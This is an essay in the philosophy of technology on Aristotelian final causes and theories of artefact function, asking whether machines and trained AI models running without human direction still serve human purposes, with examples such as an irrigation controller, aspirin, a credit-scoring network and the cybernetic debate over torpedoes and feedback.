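# Final causes and autonomous machines: whether systems that act without human direction still serve human purposes

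## What a final cause is and how a made thing comes to have one

A final cause is what a thing or an activity is for. Cutting is the final cause of a saw, and health is the final cause of a walk someone takes to keep well. The term comes from Aristotle, who listed final causes as one of four kinds of explanation. On the traditional view, an artefact (a thing people make on purpose, such as a bed, a thermostat or a trained AI model) gets its final cause from its makers and users. This view is harder to interpret when machines act, learn or set sub-goals without anyone directing them.

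An irrigation controller on a maize farm might open a valve to water the field whenever a probe measures soil moisture below a threshold. If the farmer who installed it died and no heir came forward, a solar panel could keep it running all summer. Would the controller still have a purpose? One could say yes, because it would still do exactly what the farmer installed it to do, or no, because nobody would harvest the maize. Both answers are reasonable, which suggests that the question combines several separate questions.

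### Four kinds of explanation

Aristotle, in *Physics (Selections)*, starts from the observation that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it. A "cause" in his sense is whatever answers a why-question, so the word covers more than it does in modern English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* works through his four kinds on a bronze statue:

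- The material cause is the bronze, which the caster melts and pours and which is still there in the finished statue.
- The formal cause is the shape, since the shape makes the thing a statue.
- The efficient cause is the source of the change. A modern reader expects the sculptor here. Aristotle thinks the art of bronze-casting is the more exact answer, because that body of knowledge explains which steps lead from a lump of metal to a statue.
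- The final cause is that for the sake of which the steps take place. The caster makes a model, prepares a mould and melts the metal, all for the sake of the statue.

That last entry gives the final cause of the making. Aristotle treats the purpose of the finished article separately, by distinguishing making from using. A helmsman knows what form a helm should have, while the carpenter knows which wood to make it from, and Aristotle concludes that the art of using a thing is also "in a sense directive". The helm is shaped for steering, which the helmsman does. Theories of artefact function disagree about whether the maker's plan or the user's practice ultimately determines what the thing is for.

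A last stage counts as an end in this sense only if it is also the best. Aristotle therefore criticizes a poet for writing, apparently of a dead man, that he has reached the end for which he was born. The pump on the maize farm will eventually seize up, but that is not its purpose.

### Nature and art

Aristotle's main contrast is between artefacts and things that exist by nature, which for him include animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water). A natural thing has within itself a source of motion and rest, where "motion" includes growth and alteration. A bed or coat, considered as a bed or coat, has no such source. It can fall or rot, but it does so because of what it is made of.

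Aristotle takes his illustration from an earlier thinker, Antiphon, who said that if a wooden bed were planted in the ground and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the wood is the bed's real nature and its arrangement is incidental. Aristotle accepts the observation but points out that human beings are born from human beings. Living things therefore do reproduce their form, so by Antiphon's own test the form is their nature.

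An intrinsic end belongs to a thing by its own nature, as growth belongs to a plant, while an external end comes from the thing's makers or users. Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle’s Intrinsic Teleology*, points out that scholars who call Aristotle's natural ends "intrinsic" can mean any of four things: that the good is immanent in the thing rather than transcendent, that reaching the end has value in itself, that the thing itself benefits, or that the cause of the movement towards the end lies inside the thing. A frog's development meets all four descriptions. A knife fits them poorly, since its sharpness benefits whoever makes or uses it but not the knife itself.

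The irrigation controller is a harder case, at least on the fourth description, because it opens its own valve, so in a mechanical sense the cause of its movement is inside it. Aristotle's requirement is stricter. He says that no artefact contains the source of its own production, and that a thing can cause changes in itself without doing so in virtue of what it is. His example is a doctor who cures himself. The doctor and the patient are the same man, but he has the art of medicine because he is a doctor, not because he is a patient. The controller likewise moves itself by means of circuitry that an engineer put there.

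Fourie (2025) applies this to AI in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*. On his account, an advanced AI system may have feedback loops, rich internal dynamics and even the ability to modify itself, and still lack any inner principle that fixes its end the way an oak's nature fixes the oak's. People impose its ends through design, training and deployment. He adds that AI systems, unlike a bed, involve several levels of making, in which hardware is the material for a trained model, the model for a deployed service, and the service for an institution. Different people may impose different ends at each level, and those ends can conflict. Fourie's conclusion depends on classing AI systems as artefacts in Aristotle's sense, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that a machine that rewrites itself is no longer an artefact. Lauzon, who writes about Aristotle and not about machines,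 argues that Aristotle recognised intermediate cases, in which the relation between an agent and what it acts on is neither strictly intrinsic nor strictly extrinsic.

### Ends without deliberation

Aristotle argues that something can have an end without a mind that has the end in view. He does this by answering an objection that he raises himself. Rain falls because vapour rises and cools, not in order to make the corn grow, and teeth may be similar. The front teeth may come up sharp and the molars broad through material necessity, and suit the animal only by coincidence. Aristotle replies that coincidences are rare by definition, whereas teeth come up this way always or nearly always. Since things happen either by coincidence or for an end, he concludes that teeth grow for an end.

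Aristotle's argument is not a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He offers final causes as the best explanation of the regular fit between an animal's teeth and its needs. The argument is much weaker now that natural selection explains that fit without final causes. The same passage contains a rough forerunner of natural selection, which Aristotle connects with Empedocles, in which creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived and the rest perished.

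Aristotle's remark about craft has lasted better. He says it is absurd to deny that purpose is present because we do not see the agent deliberating, since "art does not deliberate" either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he adds, the wood would turn into ships by nature. He seems to mean that the steps of shipbuilding are purposive because of their order, each one preparing for the next and all of them leading to a ship, and that this order would be the same whether or not anyone stopped to think about it. This is why he can name the sculptor's art, rather than the sculptor, as the efficient cause of a statue. That explanation leaves out beliefs, desires and intentions, although one can add them to explain what is distinctive about a particular sculptor's work.

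A final cause is therefore different from a conscious intention, even when an intention gave rise to it. A saw in a drawer is for cutting even while nobody is thinking about saws. The farmer's intention ended when the farmer died, if not before. Whether the controller's purpose ended with it is a separate question, and the fact that nothing in the pump house deliberates does not answer it.

The close association between purposes and minds comes largely from writers after Aristotle. According to *Final Causes and the Clockwork Universe*, medieval Christianity and Renaissance Neoplatonism turned Aristotle's final causes, which had involved no intention, into ideas in the mind of a divine artisan. To ask what a natural thing was for then meant asking what God had planned, and Descartes thought it rash to claim to know that. The Encyclopedia of Early Modern Philosophy and the Sciences (2019)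 describes how most of the leading philosophers of the seventeenth century also wanted to explain all natural change through the motions and collisions of matter, without ends inside nature. In *New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon wrote that the final cause "rather corrupts than advances the sciences", though he made an exception for the sciences of human action. Artefacts come under that exception because a clockmaker's plan exists before the clock and guides its making, so one can say what a clock is for without supposing that the brass strives toward anything. The rejection of final causes in nature was never complete, because explaining nature without them proved very hard and some writers kept them or brought them back. But anyone who inherits the idea that ends exist only in minds will find it natural to conclude that a machine running without human supervision has no end, a conclusion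 that Aristotle's own account does not support.

### Aim and beneficiary

Aristotle notes in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) that "for the sake of" has two meanings. It can refer to the end an act is meant to achieve or to the being the act is meant to benefit. Medicine, the stock example, is for the sake of health in the first sense and for the sake of the patient in the second.

Gelber, in *Two Ways of Being For an End*, doubts that this is what Aristotle meant. Aristotle refers to the distinction five times in his surviving works but never explains it. She finds a better guide in his treatise on the generation of animals, where he says that a flute teacher and a flute are both for the sake of the flute player. The teacher aims to produce a player, while the flute is for the player to use. On her reading, the second sense refers to the user of an instrument, and any benefit to the user is a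 by-product. She knows of no passage where Aristotle says that tools benefit their users, although he does say that tools benefit from use. Most commentators keep the older reading, and the Greek grammar allows it.

The two readings have different implications for an unattended machine. The controller's aim, moist soil for the maize, has not changed. If the second sense concerns a user, the controller lost its user when the farmer died. If it concerns a beneficiary, it is less clear whether the controller has lost one, because a passer-by might pick the maize and eat it. Gelber grants that aims and benefits really do differ, though she denies that Aristotle had this difference in mind here, and she notes that someone can benefit from a thing merely by chance. The passer-by benefits from the controller in that way, and it would be odd to say that the controller is for passers-by.

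### Final goals and two kinds of autonomy

In writing on AI, the term "final goal" can be confused with "final cause". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it reach another goal. Fourie traces the discussion to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, who argued that capable agents with very different final goals would tend to find the same intermediate aims useful, such as acquiring resources. Fourie recommends reading words like "pursue" as descriptions of how a system functions, not as claims about its inner life.

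A system's final goal can differ from its final cause. A chess program's final goal is checkmate, because it selects moves that lead towards checkmate and has no further goal that checkmate serves. Its final cause is something different, such as giving people a good game or helping them train. A program that checkmated every beginner in twelve moves would reach its final goal each time but could still be useless for what its makers wanted.

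A system's purpose is what the people who made or use it want it to achieve, while its objective is the measurable quantity or instruction they build or train it to satisfy. The farmer's purpose was a harvest. The farmer gave the controller the objective of keeping the moisture reading above the threshold because wet soil usually helps maize grow.

"Autonomous" also covers two different conditions. Operational autonomy means working without human intervention from moment to moment. The controller has it, and so does a delivery robot that finds its own way round a blocked street. Full autonomy means being able to change one's own ultimate goals. The robot would have to be able to give up delivering parcels for some other goal. Setting sub-goals is not enough, since a robot that decides to recharge before its next trip is still choosing a means to its existing goal. A change in behaviour is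 not enough either. A robot that starts circling a car park because its map is corrupted has not revised any goal. If nobody is directing a machine, it follows only that the machine has operational autonomy.

### Four questions in place of one

The question of whether a machine "still serves human purposes" can mean at least four things. The working division below draws on Aristotle's notions of aim and beneficiary, but it is not his. The machine in each example serves human purposes in one of these senses but not in another.

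1. Origin: did the system's end come from people? Wild bees that pollinate an orchard do the grower a real service, so they pass on benefit. They fail on origin, because no person gave them the end of feeding their colony.
2. Present aim: does the system's behaviour still tend to that end? Suppose the moisture probe corrodes and reads "dry" permanently. The controller's end came from people, but the controller now floods the field and drowns the maize.
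3. Correction: can people change the system or stop it? A spacecraft with a dead radio receiver can go on photographing a planet just as its engineers planned. Its behaviour tends to the end they gave it, and nobody can send it a new instruction.
4. Benefit: does the system in fact serve people's purposes? The owner of a car alarm that goes off whenever a lorry passes can silence it with a button, so the alarm passes on correction. Until the owner does so, it keeps the street awake and protects nothing.

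Whether people can correct a system, and whether it benefits them, depends on which people we mean. A thief with the password can correct a system as effectively as its owner can, and a system that serves its owner may harm the neighbours. Gelber's "user" fits correction better than benefit, since using a tool normally includes being able to stop.

On the maize farm the answers are mixed. The controller's end came from people, and its behaviour still tends to that end. Anyone who gets into the pump house can close the valve. But the farmer will not get the harvest, so the controller fails on benefit, even if a passer-by picks some of the maize. The origin of its end is also less simple than it looks, because the manufacturer may have designed the controller for golf courses and the farmer may have been the first to use it on a crop.

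## Who or what fixes the purpose of an artefact

The irrigation controller's purpose depends on whether the manufacturer's plans count, the farmer's, or nobody's. Philosophers usually treat this as a question about an artefact's function. Their main accounts base that function on the designer's intention, users' plans and practices, the history of copying that produced the artefact, or its contribution to a larger system.

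Four awkward cases help distinguish these answers. The first is the controller after the farmer has died and its manufacturer has gone. The second is aspirin, which people traditionally took for pain and now also take to prevent blood clots. The third is a smart electricity meter whose backers wanted different things. The ministry hoped households would see how much power they were using and cut down, while the power company wanted to stop paying meter readers. The fourth is a can opener so badly made that it cannot open a can.

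### The designer's intention

On the simplest view, an artefact has a function because somebody intends it to. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* states the view as follows: an item has a function F if and only if an agent designs, produces or uses it with the intention of doing F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts, Karen Neander contrasts artefacts with living things. Birds' wings got their function from a very long history of natural selection, whereas a designer gives an artefact its function at once, merely by choosing it in the belief or hope that it will have the desired effect.

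The maker's intention explains the functions of inventions well. The first zip had the function of joining two edges of cloth, although no earlier zip had done so, and a prototype that jammed had the same function. A can opener's function is equally easy to explain, since its maker wanted it to open cans.

New uses are a harder case for the intentionalist view, because it implies that artefacts have too many functions. A woman who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe intends to use the heel as a hammer, so on this view the heel has the function of hammering, just as a hammer does. Most people would say that a hammer is for hammering, while a shoe can merely be used for it. Similarly, the first patient to take aspirin against clots would have given the tablet a new function by swallowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an intentionalist can distinguish a function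 from a mere use only by finding a difference between the intentions. Artiga adds a counterexample from sociology. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of being a group, and sociologists count this as a "latent" function of the pole, though nobody in the tribe intended it.

When an artefact has several makers, the view must also explain when their intentions count as a single intention. A chapter in *Doing Things with Things* acknowledges this problem but sets it aside, arguing that whether intention is enough to establish a function does not depend on how many people share it. This is reasonable when the designers agree, but the ministry and the power company never agreed on what the meter was for. Combining their intentions either gives the meter two functions or leaves a dispute over who had the right to decide.

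### Use plans and practices

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with artefacts. A use plan is a series of considered actions, some involving objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. For example, the steps for making coffee, such as putting water in the pot and coffee in the filter, form a use plan for both the percolator and the grounds. Designing then consists mainly of working out such a plan and telling other people about it.

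Houkes and Vermaas go on to define when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an item. The ascription is relative to a use plan and to some body of knowledge, which they call an account, and it has to meet these conditions:

- Intention: the person believes that the item has a certain physical or chemical capacity, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of that capacity.
- Causal role: the person can justify those beliefs from the account.
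- Evolution: the person has passed the plan on to others and vouched for it, or has received it along with testimony that its designer held those beliefs.

The initials give the theory its name, ICE. "Evolution" here means handing on a plan, and has little to do with natural selection.

Houkes and Vermaas give the example of an aspirin tablet, which is a painkiller when someone takes it as an occasional high dose and a blood thinner when someone takes it as part of a plan of lower daily doses. The smart meter likewise has one function under the ministry's plan and another under the power company's. Driving a nail with a hammer is proper use and driving it with a shoe heel is not, because society privileges some plans over others, typically those drawn up by recognised designers, and only carrying out a privileged plan counts as proper use. Houkes and Vermaas accept that a good deal of relativity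 remains. For example, the Rhine is properly a cooling agent for industry along one stretch and swimming water along another.

Beth Preston, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, gives less weight to individual plans. Plates are for holding food, though people also stand pot plants on them and stack them to press the water out of tofu. Holding food is a plate's proper function, because people have kept making plates for that. Preston calls the other uses system functions, which plates have because of their role in some arrangement. People's intentions have a history too, since nobody could intend to use a plate as a saucer for a pot plant except in a culture that has both. Preston therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first, because the same social process reproduces both. On this view, the purpose of smart meters would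 depend on what people keep making and installing them for, and the dispute between the ministry and the power company would not settle it.

### Selection and copying

Preston took her notion of proper function from Ruth Millikan, who defines it by history. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version in which a thing has F as a proper function only if it meets one of two conditions, and meeting one is close to being enough:

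1. The thing is a copy of earlier things that actually did F, partly thanks to the properties it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
2. The thing is the product of some earlier device that had the proper function of doing F, and that normally gets F done by producing a thing of this kind.

An ordinary can opener meets the copying condition, because factories keep copying its design as long as earlier copies open cans. A thing that meets the other condition has what Millikan calls a derived proper function. Her favourite example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has turned before. That exact shade never helped an ancestor survive, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so the shade has the derived function of camouflage. Millikan argues that human intentions are also products of evolution, and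 that their function is to bring about what is intended. A can opener of an entirely new design therefore gets the function of opening cans from its designer's intention, even if it does not work.

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) also requires that the copied trait have won out over actual competitors because of its effect. She adds this requirement because every stage of a cyclical process helps to bring about its own recurrence, and she does not want to say that every such stage has a function.

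Millikan herself raises a problem with relying on history. Suppose that drifting molecules accidentally formed an exact double of you. Its heart would pump blood, but on her account that would not be its proper function, because the heart would not be a copy of anything. Many people find it obvious that the double's heart must have the same function as yours. Millikan replies that she is describing what purposes in the actual world consist in, as a chemist describes what water consists of, and that nothing so complex has ever come about without the right sort of history.

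On this theory, new uses take time to become functions. When doctors first gave patients aspirin against clots, the tablets were copies of tablets that had relieved pain, so relieving pain was their proper function. The act of giving the tablet had a different function, preventing clots, which derived from the doctor's intention. Once manufacturers were making tablets because earlier ones had prevented clots, preventing clots became a proper function of the new tablets as well. The smart meter's function also depends partly on facts that neither backer controls. Suppose power companies order more meters because the first batch saved on meter-reading rounds, while households use as much electricity as before. Saving on those rounds is then the function the later meters have through copying, and cutting consumption is at most a function derived from the ministry's intention.

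Artiga argues that appealing to intentions can explain cases that are difficult for a pure history of selection, such as inventions, while a history of copying can explain latent functions. He therefore combines the two. In a paradigm case of artefact function, people have reproduced things of that type partly because those things did F, and some agent with control designs, produces or intends to use this one for F. Aspirin's use against clots presumably began as a marginal case and became a paradigm one.

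### The contribution to a larger system

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects an assumption he found almost everywhere in the earlier literature, that the point of naming a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. For him, as Millikan explains, a function is a capacity of a part that helps to account for some capacity of the whole system. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a spam filter's role within an email system.

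The analyst chooses which capacity to explain. Someone explaining how a washing machine cleans clothes will assign functions to the drum and the pump. Someone explaining why the dishes rattle when the machine runs can assign different functions to the same parts, and neither analysis is wrong. New uses and disagreements between makers therefore cause no difficulty. Aspirin had a role in preventing clots before any doctor knew of it, and the meter has whatever roles it plays in the power company's accounts or the household's.

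A function in Cummins's sense is a contribution to some system, not a purpose. Clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but producing rain is not what clouds are for. It would likewise be a mistake to infer a machine's purpose from its contribution to some system. Millikan points out that Cummins explicitly sets aside purposes and the intentions of designers and users, so it would be unfair to fault him for not explaining them.

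### Why a broken thing still has a purpose

Cummins's account differs from the others in how it treats a defective can opener. If a part's function is a capacity it has, then a can opener that cannot open cans does not have the function of opening them, and it has not malfunctioned, just as a cloud that passes over without raining has not malfunctioned. Millikan concludes that there is no malfunction in Cummins's sense of function, although other philosophers have tried to add an account of dysfunction to his approach.

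Calling something defective requires a standard that it falls short of, and an end supplies that standard. Intentionalists take the standard from what the maker wanted, Houkes and Vermaas from the use plan, and Millikan from what the thing's ancestors did. None of these accounts requires approval of the end. A deaf ear has hearing as its proper function, in Millikan's sense, whether or not hearing is a good thing.

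Lynne Rudder Baker sets out the conditions for malfunction in more detail in "The Metaphysics of Malfunction", a paper in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (2009), edited by Houkes and Vermaas. She proposes that an artefact malfunctions when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions its designers had in mind, and it fails to perform that function. The function must also be physically possible to perform. A car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old cannot work. A perpetual motion machine has the function of producing perpetual motion, but Baker prefers not to call its failure a malfunction because nothing could perform that function.

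Baker's definition of malfunction has an odd result for unattended machines. If the controller's moisture probe corrodes after the farmer's death and the controller floods the field, it has not malfunctioned under this definition, because no operator is trying to do anything. Baker calls the definition "an initial stab", and one could repair it by asking whether a competent person set the machine running. The flooding then counts as a malfunction, but only because the controller is still for watering maize. A landslip that blocked a stream and flooded the same field would not have failed at anything. Bad results are therefore poor evidence that a machine has no purpose, because if they are bad by the standard of what the machine is for, it must be for something.

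### What a trained model is for

The makers of a trained AI model do not design most of its workings. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary system called SmartCredit that gives loan applicants a credit score. Its programmers start with a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They feed it the records of past applicants and compare its output with the score a human assessor gave each person. An automatic procedure then tries small changes to the weights and keeps those that bring the output closer to the assessor's score. The training objective is agreement with the old scores, while the bank's purpose is presumably to lend to people who will repay. Nobody chose the roughly 150,000 weights one by one, and the same network trained on different data might have learned to guess people's politics.

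If the designers' intention fixes the function, the model as a whole has the function of scoring credit. Ferrario likewise classifies AI systems by the technical capability that people design them to provide. He treats retraining as part of their nature, so a system can remain the same system after its weights change if it still does the same job and stays comparably trustworthy. But the credit model's designers had no intentions about particular units. When Lucie, the applicant in the story, asks what one unit's output of 13,483 means, the bank first insists that only the network as a whole means anything.

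The ICE theory has its own difficulty here, because it requires people to justify their belief that the item has the capacity they rely on. Elementary physics can justify that belief for a percolator. The bank would have to cite SmartCredit's record on past cases, which gives it less reason to expect the capacity to last when the applicants change.

A selection theory explains more about the inner workings. Training resembles selection because it keeps a weight setting for its effect on the error score, but it adjusts a single network, whereas evolution involves many organisms that reproduce and compete. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) objects that selection theories carry over to AI only imperfectly, because engineers set up the selection, and proposes instead that AI systems sustain their purposes by regulating themselves. Derived functions may help. Roloff,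 in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that Millikan's theory can assign functions to the products of selection within a single organism's lifetime, and training looks like the nearest equivalent in a machine. A unit that came to respond to late payments would then have a function derived from the training procedure, which gets its own function from the programmers.

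Training, though, rewarded agreement with the old scores. If the old assessors marked people down for living in certain neighbourhoods, a unit that detects addresses there is doing what training kept it for, regardless of what the bank wants. An engineer using Cummins's method could assign the same unit a role without this history, by finding out what it contributes to the scoring, but this would show her how the network works, not its purpose.

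Cappelen and Dever's second example is a program that picks out loans likely to default. Its programmer changes the feedback to weight each mistake by the money it costs the bank. The program may now make more mistakes about which loans will default, but profits rise. Whether it has got worse depends on whether its purpose is to detect defaults or to detect costly defaults. Eventually the programmer trains it on the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise again, and nobody can say any longer what the program is detecting in an application.

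One could say that a bank's loan-scoring program looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. Cappelen and Dever compare a human adviser who gives that answer when the bank asks for his method. The bank would think he was holding something back, because he has explained why he looks for a certain feature without naming it. If the program can also revise its own scoring rule, the programmers might supply a higher rule for judging the revisions, but an answer based on that rule is even more abstract. People can therefore know quite well what a system is for while having little idea how it achieves that purpose.

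### Designers, survival or the partnership

Cappelen and Dever use purpose to explain what makes an output of SmartCredit count as a judgement that Lucie is a high risk. They suggest that this depends on what the output is for in guiding action, but they leave open what gives it that purpose. They list three options without arguing for any of them. The purpose might come from the function the designers intended, perhaps in a complicated way, since other AI systems sometimes do the designing. It might come from whatever promotes the system's own survival, or the equivalent of survival for an AI system. Or it might belong to the people and the AI system in combination.

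These options can give different answers, as in the same chapter's example of wasps that trainers teach to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. The purpose of a wasp's flight towards the smell is to find explosives if the trainers' intentions fix it, and to find sugar if the wasp's survival does. If the wasp and handler are considered together, the purpose might be to keep people away from a bomb.

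Survival is a plausible source of purposes for a wasp, because wasps were feeding themselves long before anyone trained them, but SmartCredit has no such past. The closest it comes to survival is that the bank keeps running it because the scores are useful to the bank, so the survival option still makes its purposes depend on people. That would not be true of a system that could keep itself running without anyone's approval. Cappelen and Dever would choose between the options by asking which gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, and they think the answer is far from obvious.

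### When the makers and users are gone

Even if purposes come from makers, it does not follow that an artefact loses its purpose when its maker is gone. People keep their names after the parents who chose them have died. On Neander's version of intentionalism, a designer gives an artefact its function by choosing it for an effect, and the designer does not have to keep choosing it. This is compatible with Baker's view that nothing could be a carrot peeler or a driving licence in a world without minds, because other minds remain after a maker dies. If everyone died, the world would still be one where people had once made carrot peelers, and Baker's wording does not settle whether that is enough for the objects to remain carrot peelers.

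On Millikan's theory, the controller gets its function from its history, which the manufacturer's later death cannot change. Critics worry that a theory like hers makes functions too hard to lose. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, adds a condition about contributing to a goal, partly to explain how evolution can take a function away. Under a similar condition, the controller might lose its function once the farm had no goals left, but this would happen because the farming had ended, not because the manufacturer had died. On Cummins's account, the controller has no purpose, only a role in moistening the soil, which it keeps for as long as it works.

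The claim is more plausible on theories that base an artefact's function on its use. If the heel of a shoe has the function of hammering only because someone is hammering with it, it loses that function when she puts the shoe back on. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that an object might stop being what it was once carrying out its use plan is impossible or generally irrational. On this view, a car wrecked beyond repair would no longer be a car, and an airliner retired to an exhibition would be a museum piece.

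The controller still works, and a new tenant with the manual could have it watering a crop the same afternoon. On the ICE theory, it would lose its function if the plan for using it were lost. If every manual had gone and nobody remembered what the controller did, nobody could ascribe the old function to it. An engineer who took it apart might work out a plan of her own, but then she would arguably be its new designer. Until then, it could still be an artefact, at least for Toyoshima and Koslicki, whose framework allows for artefacts without an artefactual function.

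On Cappelen and Dever's last option, a purpose belongs to people and an AI system in combination, so it cannot outlast the people. But the combination would still exist if SmartCredit's original programmers all died and the bank went on lending. There is even less reason to think a model has lost its purpose when its makers have merely stopped watching it, because its users still rely on it and its makers could start watching again.

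## Whether a goal-seeking machine has a purpose of its own

The worry that autonomous machines might abandon human purposes for their own depends on whether a machine can have an intrinsic end, meaning an end of its own. A sheepdog that leaves the flock to chase a rabbit replaces the shepherd's end with its own, but a kite that breaks its string has no end of its own to pursue. If all machines are like the kite, an unattended machine can break, do damage or go on working for nobody, but it cannot replace human ends with its own.

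### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War engineers built weapons that steered themselves, and these behaved more like the dog than the kite. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that such machines are purposeful in the same sense as animals. Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer, and their seven-page paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs alone, leaving aside what is inside it. "Behaviour" then means any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, and they sort it by a series of divisions:

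- Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy for what it does, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for any correction.
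- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it aims at where the goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place the mouse is heading for.

A target-seeking torpedo steers by negative feedback. It picks up a signal from a ship, registers how far off course it is, and turns its rudder to reduce the error. The feedback is "negative" because it holds back movements that would otherwise carry the torpedo past its target. If the corrections are too strong, the torpedo overshoots, corrects even harder in the other direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses.

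Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents* that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people overshoot in widening swings, as a machine with faulty feedback can. Rosenblueth immediately said yes. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, can sit quite still, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. Wiener, Rosenblueth and their co-author suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The parallel is good evidence that one analysis can cover how animals and machines steer, but it has no bearing on whose goal the steering serves.

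Rosenblueth and his co-authors did not think that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to produce random results. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes but can also fire them at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. They do call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that its target helps to control its movements. This is a weaker claim than that it has an intrinsic end in the Aristotelian sense. The irrigation controller on the maize farm would also pass their test, since its valve responds to the gap between the soil's moisture and a threshold, and so would a lavatory cistern. *The Things We Do* compares the modern flush toilet with the water clock of Ktesibios, an ancient Greek engineer who kept the flow of water steady by keeping a vessel filled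 to a constant level.

Nahas describes a 1915 thought experiment by Edwin Holt, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, who imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. With one spot and one fin, it can only turn in circles. With a second pair the other way round, it swims towards the light, and a further reflex that responds to heat keeps it from burning itself. The creature as a whole is directed at the light, although none of its individual reflexes is directed at anything. If Holt was right, a machine can be directed at a goal without any special ingredient.

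"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also sets final causes aside. It attributes teleology's bad name to the idea that a later event can cause an earlier one, and calls purposefulness in its own sense "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas finds this odd, and thinks it most likely means that purpose belongs to the description of a thing's outward behaviour and causes to the study of its inner workings. If so, one can call a torpedo purposeful without saying what torpedoes are for.

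### Taylor's objections and the runaway car

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argues that these definitions include far too much. He points out that a still object would count as behaving if the things around it moved. He also objects that "correlation" is never defined, and takes it to mean any mutual relation between two things. On that reading, final conditions are very easy to reach. A runaway tractor that crashes into a barn has supplied its own energy and ended up in a definite spatial relation to the barn, but nobody would say it had been trying to get there.

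Requiring feedback excludes the tractor, since no signal from the barn was steering it, but it does not answer Taylor's further objection. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also leaves scrap metal on the seabed. We call the hit the goal, rather than the scrap, partly because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

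In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. As Nahas notes, they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. This made the category even wider. Their main reply is an example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, of a car pursuing a man. They saw no important difference, for an analysis of the car's behaviour, between a car with a driver and one with automatic controls.

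The reply partly answers the charge that goals are arbitrary. If the man dodges behind a tree and the car goes round it, or someone leaves a hot stove in the road and the car ignores it, each trial rules out some candidates for the goal. An observer could learn a good deal from such trials without asking who built the car or why. But when the car has a driver, the goal of running the man down is the driver's, and nobody thinks it is also the car's. Since the car behaves the same way with or without a driver, we cannot conclude from its behaviour that the automatic car has a goal of its own.

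Taylor replied again, this time with his own account of purpose. An agent acts purposefully when it acts out of a desire for something and a belief that the action will help bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man who sits down on a chair without thinking believes that it will hold him, even if it then collapses. This account also covers goals that do not exist, a difficulty that the philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed in 1959. A cat may wait at a mouse hole with no mouse in it, and an absent mouse cannot send the cat any signals, so purpose cannot consist only of feedback from the goal. This is a problem for the 1943 definition more than for machines in general, because a chess program can search for an hour for a forced win that does not exist.

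### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

If purposes require beliefs and desires, then plants and amoebas have none, and for machines the dispute becomes one about machine minds. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas took a different line. He published a critique of cybernetics in 1953 and included a version of it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought that Rosenblueth and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. One can set out his argument like this:

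1. A thing serves a purpose if it is useful for an end that somebody has. It has a purpose only if the end is its own.
2. An end is a thing's own only if it matters to that thing whether it reaches the end.
3. Reaching an end can matter only to something with needs, which stands to lose by failing.
4. A thing has needs only if its continued existence depends on what it does. An organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it dies if it stops.
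5. The existence of a feedback machine does not depend on its activity. The machine exists whether it is running or at rest.
6. A feedback machine therefore has no needs and no purpose of its own, although it can serve the purposes of others.

The torpedo supports Jonas's argument because it destroys itself when it succeeds and is unharmed if it stays in its tube. A trained AI model fits the fifth premise at least as well, because an engineer can stop it, leave its weights on a disk for a year and start it again. Jonas also thought that cybernetics had an incomplete picture of animals. It gave machines counterparts of perception (sensors) and movement (motors and rudders), but not of appetite or fear, which turn what an animal perceives into a reason to move.

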